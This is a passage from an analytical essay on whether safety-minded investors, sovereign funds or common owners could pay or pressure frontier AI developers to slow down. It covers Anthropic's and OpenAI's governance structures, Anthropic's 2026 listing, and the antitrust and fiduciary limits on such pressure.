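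Only the sovereign wealth funds could pay indefinitely. Nine billion dollars is less than 0.5% of the Norwegian fund, and Norway's budget rule lets the government draw about 3% of the fund each year. However, the fund's mandate is to earn the highest return it can at an acceptable risk. In November 2025, the Norwegian parliament suspended new exclusions of companies on ethical grounds, after the finance minister warned that the fund's ethical rules might force it to sell its shares in companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. The same parliament is unlikely to pay an American company to earn less.

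Other state funds have invested in frontier developers, but on ordinary commercial terms. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, as Dubach reports. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Abu Dhabi also wants data centres, which gives it a reason to prefer developers that grow quickly.

### Rivals would keep racing

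If a fund did pay Anthropic $9 billion a year to give up coding, Anthropic could buy as much compute as before. But OpenAI would still earn its own coding revenue and would probably win many of Anthropic's former customers, so it would have at least as much reason to improve its coding models.

Offering the same deal to every developer would change the rivals' incentives, but it would cost $45 billion a year for five developers of Anthropic's size. Each would also want more if the others accepted, because the last company selling a good coding model could charge a very high price.

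An investor with that much money might do better to spend it on lobbying for a law. Registered federal lobbying in the United States totals about $4.5 billion a year, half of what it would cost to compensate Anthropic alone. Lobbying might fail, whereas a subsidy would certainly help the developer that received it. But a law would also bind developers that refused a subsidy.

### Structures that hold investors off

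A developer might not need investors who put safety before returns if ordinary investors couldn't force it to maximise profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to prevent investors from doing so.

| Structure | Who appoints directors | What it can block | Does it supply money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the charter says otherwise | Nothing directly, though some shareholders can sue | No |
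| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust elects four of the seven | Nothing directly, but it can replace the directors it elects | No |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board | Payments to investors above the cap | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's control, since 2025 | The Foundation appoints and can remove all of them | Its safety committee can stop a release | It owns shares and makes grants, but does not pay for OpenAI's compute |

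The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they need to own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares. Courts defer to directors who have made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. The law therefore protects such a board whether or not it gives up coding revenue.

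Companies can also give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority of shareholders to approve such a change, unless a company's charter sets a higher threshold.

Anthropic's Trust has more power because it chooses most of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect their own successors. They can't dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but they could elect directors who would. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. So the Trust couldn't order Anthropic to neglect coding, and would have to find four directors willing to do it.

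In October, shortly before the listing, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust's three directors served alongside three elected by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public.

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most say would be those who had promised away the most money. That is a sensible safeguard against greed. It is a weaker one against employees' belief that Anthropic must stay ahead, which they can hold without any financial motive. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". There is no publicly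 known case of it overruling management, and it did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its promise to pause in February 2026.

OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap was too high to make anyone cautious, since an investor who had already made 50 times its money could still double it. Investors still objected to it. When SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, it kept the right to put in less if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares that October.

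The nonprofit's board had used its strongest power two years earlier, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days with a mostly new board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI's employees and its main supplier of compute could take the company's value elsewhere.

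The OpenAI Foundation now owns about a quarter of OpenAI and appoints its directors. The Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members when this structure began, which makes it harder for one to check the other. The Foundation's safety committee could have stopped the release of GPT-6 Astra after its inconclusive safety tests, but did not. OpenAI did shelve the model's successor a few weeks later.

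A foundation that controls a company may also want it to compete harder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which lost much of its lead in obesity drugs to the American company Eli Lilly. In October 2025 the foundation forced out the chair and most of the independent directors because it thought they had responded too slowly. It had the power to put its mission first and decided that the mission required market share. Anthropic's founders similarly argue that a safety-minded company must stay at the frontier.

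### What the listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June (L.A. Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026), but has not gone ahead. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). In November, its president, Greg Brockman, was still preparing for a listing in 2027 (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

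Anthropic told its new shareholders that safety might cost them money. It warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value. It also wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports. These warnings would make it hard for an investor who later sued over a lost coding business to claim they hadn't known the risk.

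But Anthropic didn't tell investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. Its draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and gave no figure for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had separately disclosed that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. thezvi says the core of the business plan is using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Anyone buying the shares was therefore paying for fast progress in coding and an unspecified amount of restraint.

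Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's public benefit status. Any such discount was hard to see. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold them at $83, and trading opened at $111.50. Investors evidently accepted the company's stated purpose, though it had not yet cost them money.

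Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders as long as a majority of the seven founders agree. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. That lets them decide shareholder proposals and elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their votes follow those of the public shareholders.

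Shareholders can still put pressure on Anthropic without a vote, by selling their shares. A falling share price would make Anthropic's pay less attractive to researchers and its next share sale more expensive. In early 2026, mhdempsey went further in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, arguing that public listings would end the leverage of people who care about safety, because markets eventually turn every constraint on a company into something that serves growth. That seems too strong for a company whose shareholders can't replace its board.

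Anthropic has a lot of cash to protect it from such pressure. Its reserves at the end of September, the proceeds of the listing and a further $26 billion from a private sale of shares could cover a shortfall of $9 billion a year for 26 years. However, it has promised to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford a year or two of restraint, but it will need either fast growth or more money from investors to pay for the rest of its commitments.

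### Owners with stakes in several developers

If investors paid only one developer for restraint, its rivals would still be free to race. A shareholder with stakes in several developers could ask all of them for the same restraint, and many of the largest investors in AI hold such stakes.

| Investor | Developers it has a stake in | How it profits from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Sells cloud computing to both |
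| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Sells cloud computing and its own chips |
| Alphabet | Google (which it owns), Anthropic, SpaceX | Sells cloud computing and its own chips |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Sells chips to nearly everyone |
| MGX | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Invests in data centres |
| Large index funds | Every listed developer in the index | Own shares in the chip and cloud companies |

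An investor who owns shares in competing developers, which economists call common ownership, has less reason to complain when one of them holds back. Suppose an investor owns 5% of A and 5% of B. If A gives up coding and its customers move to B, the investor gains on one holding what it loses on the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each unit of capability that A alone forgoes costs shareholders who own only A an amount proportional to α. For an owner with equal stakes in two equal firms, the cost is proportional to α − β, because part of A's loss becomes B's profit.

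Researchers dispute whether common owners soften competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) found that US air fares were 3% to 7% higher because competing airlines shared large shareholders. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the same market and found no such effect.

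Even if the theory is right, it doesn't follow that common owners would want every developer to stop selling coding products. If A and B both stop, neither gets the customers' money. The owner would gain only from lower spending on the race and from lower danger. Common owners have a stronger interest in ending price cuts and duplicated training runs than in ending the sale of a popular product.

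Diversified owners have a special reason to fear a catastrophe, because it would damage everything they own. For a fund with $10 trillion of investments and 5% of Anthropic, a 20% fall in Anthropic's value would cost about $20 billion. An event that destroyed 10% of the fund's portfolio would cost it $1 trillion, so the fund would break even if Anthropic's restraint made such an event two percentage points less likely. That's a large effect for one developer to have. All developers together might achieve it, but the fund would also lose more on their shares.

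Selling compute gives the technology companies a reason not to put safety before returns. The $26 billion private placement in Anthropic came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Amazon also lends to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute.

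The Amazon deal averages $11 billion a year. By a rough calculation, if a slowdown cut the orders by a third, Amazon would lose about $1.3 billion in profit a year, assuming a 35% profit margin, roughly its cloud division's recent level. At 20 times yearly profit, that loss is worth about $26 billion. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so the stake would have to rise by up to a quarter to offset the loss. Anthropic must pay for most of what it has already ordered, so the loss would mostly come from future contracts.

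Amazon and Alphabet also report a profit when Anthropic's value rises. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune estimate that such gains made up about half of both companies' recent AI profit growth. Their shareholders might therefore notice quickly if Anthropic chose to grow more slowly. Nvidia would have more to lose than either company, since most of its business is chips for AI data centres. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI but could also earn up to $120.5 billion from renting compute to it.

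Common owners would also struggle to change what developers do. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg controls most at Meta, and Musk controls most at SpaceX. Counting the founders' share at Anthropic and the Foundation's control of OpenAI's board, a small group or a foundation can overrule the other shareholders at all five leading American developers. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares in Anthropic. These arrangements shield developers from investors who want more caution as well as from those who put profit first.

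### What competition law and fiduciary duty allow

An investor may privately tell one developer that it should slow down, but making the same request to several competitors risks breaking antitrust law. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us got toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs by assuring each that its competitors would do the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organised an illegal agreement among the toy makers. A fund that asked Anthropic to promise to slow down, and said it had obtained the same promise from OpenAI and Google, would be taking a similar risk.

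A more recent case targets shareholders themselves. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, claiming that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. The managers denied it. The Justice Department and the FTC backed the states' legal argument in 2025, and a judge let most of the case continue. If shareholders can be liable for pressing coal companies to cut production for climate reasons, they could also be liable for pressing AI developers to train less in the interest of safety.

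The Clayton Act, the main US law on mergers and shareholdings, exempts investors who buy shares "solely for investment" and don't use them to reduce competition. A coordinated request for AI developers to slow down would put that exemption at risk. The act also limits when the same person or company can have directors on the boards of competitors, which makes it harder for a common owner to coordinate them through their boards.

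Fund managers must also justify the request to the people whose money they invest. An American company pension fund has to act solely in its members' interest as members of the plan. It may consider AI risk that it expects to affect their returns, but it can't give up returns to protect the public. The diversified-owner argument might satisfy this test if the fund could show that restraint would benefit its portfolio as a whole. But its estimates of that benefit would be guesses, and a member who disagreed could sue.

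Disclosure rules are a simpler obstacle. In February 2025 the US securities regulator warned that investors with more than 5% of a company could lose the right to file a short disclosure form if they pressed management for specific measures, for example by making their votes for directors depend on whether the company adopted them. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the warning. They can still discuss AI risk with companies, but they have good reason to avoid demanding specific measures.

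### Shareholder resolutions on AI

Shareholders have mostly asked for information. In the United States their proposals are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority.

| Company and date | What the proposal requested | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation from AI | 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from AI | 17% |
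| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from AI | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the data used to train AI | 36% |

The Meta result understates the support among ordinary shareholders. Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, so 17% support overall means more than 40% of the other votes favoured the proposal, a strong result for a small investor's idea. But a report on misinformation costs a company almost nothing, and the same shareholders might vote very differently on a proposal to give up revenue.

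It has since become easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 the securities regulator said it would stop reviewing most exclusion requests that season, leaving companies to decide for themselves and risk a lawsuit if they exclude a proposal. At Anthropic, the founders can defeat any proposal.

Investors can win bigger contests when voting power is more evenly spread. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three board seats after campaigning over its climate strategy. The big index funds supported some or all of the fund's candidates. Exxon set new emissions targets for its own operations but went on to expand oil and gas production. The fund had persuaded other shareholders partly by promising better returns, and they never agreed to give up a profitable product.

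### Do only profit-maximising companies stay at the frontier?

Some critics think mission-aligned capital can't work at all. Training a frontier model takes so much compute, they argue, that only profit-seeking investors and cloud companies can supply it. These backers will choose the developer that promises the highest return. A company that gives up profitable work loses them and falls behind, so the companies left at the frontier all behave like profit-maximisers, regardless of their charters. On this view, safety advocates should stop studying board structures and concentrate on laws.

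OpenAI's history supports much of this. Its nonprofit board backed down within a week when it was about to lose employees and compute, and the company removed its profit cap when investors wanted it gone. Dubach's most likely scenario for Anthropic is milder, with safety commitments becoming a handicap and the company falling behind less constrained rivals.

Other evidence suggests that investors tolerate some decisions that don't maximise profit. Anthropic refused military terms that it considered dangerous and went to court when the Defense Department labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Investors still paid a record sum for its shares eight months after it won a preliminary injunction. Amodei had also turned down both the top job at OpenAI and a merger of the two companies in November 2023, either of which a strict profit-maximiser might have accepted.

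Investors have even funded developers with no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year while promising to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. But $3 billion would have paid for only about two months of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, was funded by its founder's hedge fund and stayed close to the frontier without needing much income from customers. Its cheap training methods and its freedom to copy richer companies' discoveries helped it do so.

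The claim is therefore too strong if it means that a frontier developer must take every profitable opportunity. It is much more plausible as a claim about how much revenue a developer can give up. Investors have tolerated refused contracts and delays of a few weeks at companies that were growing very fast. Nobody has yet asked them to fund tens of billions of dollars of compute a year for a developer that had given up its best-selling product.
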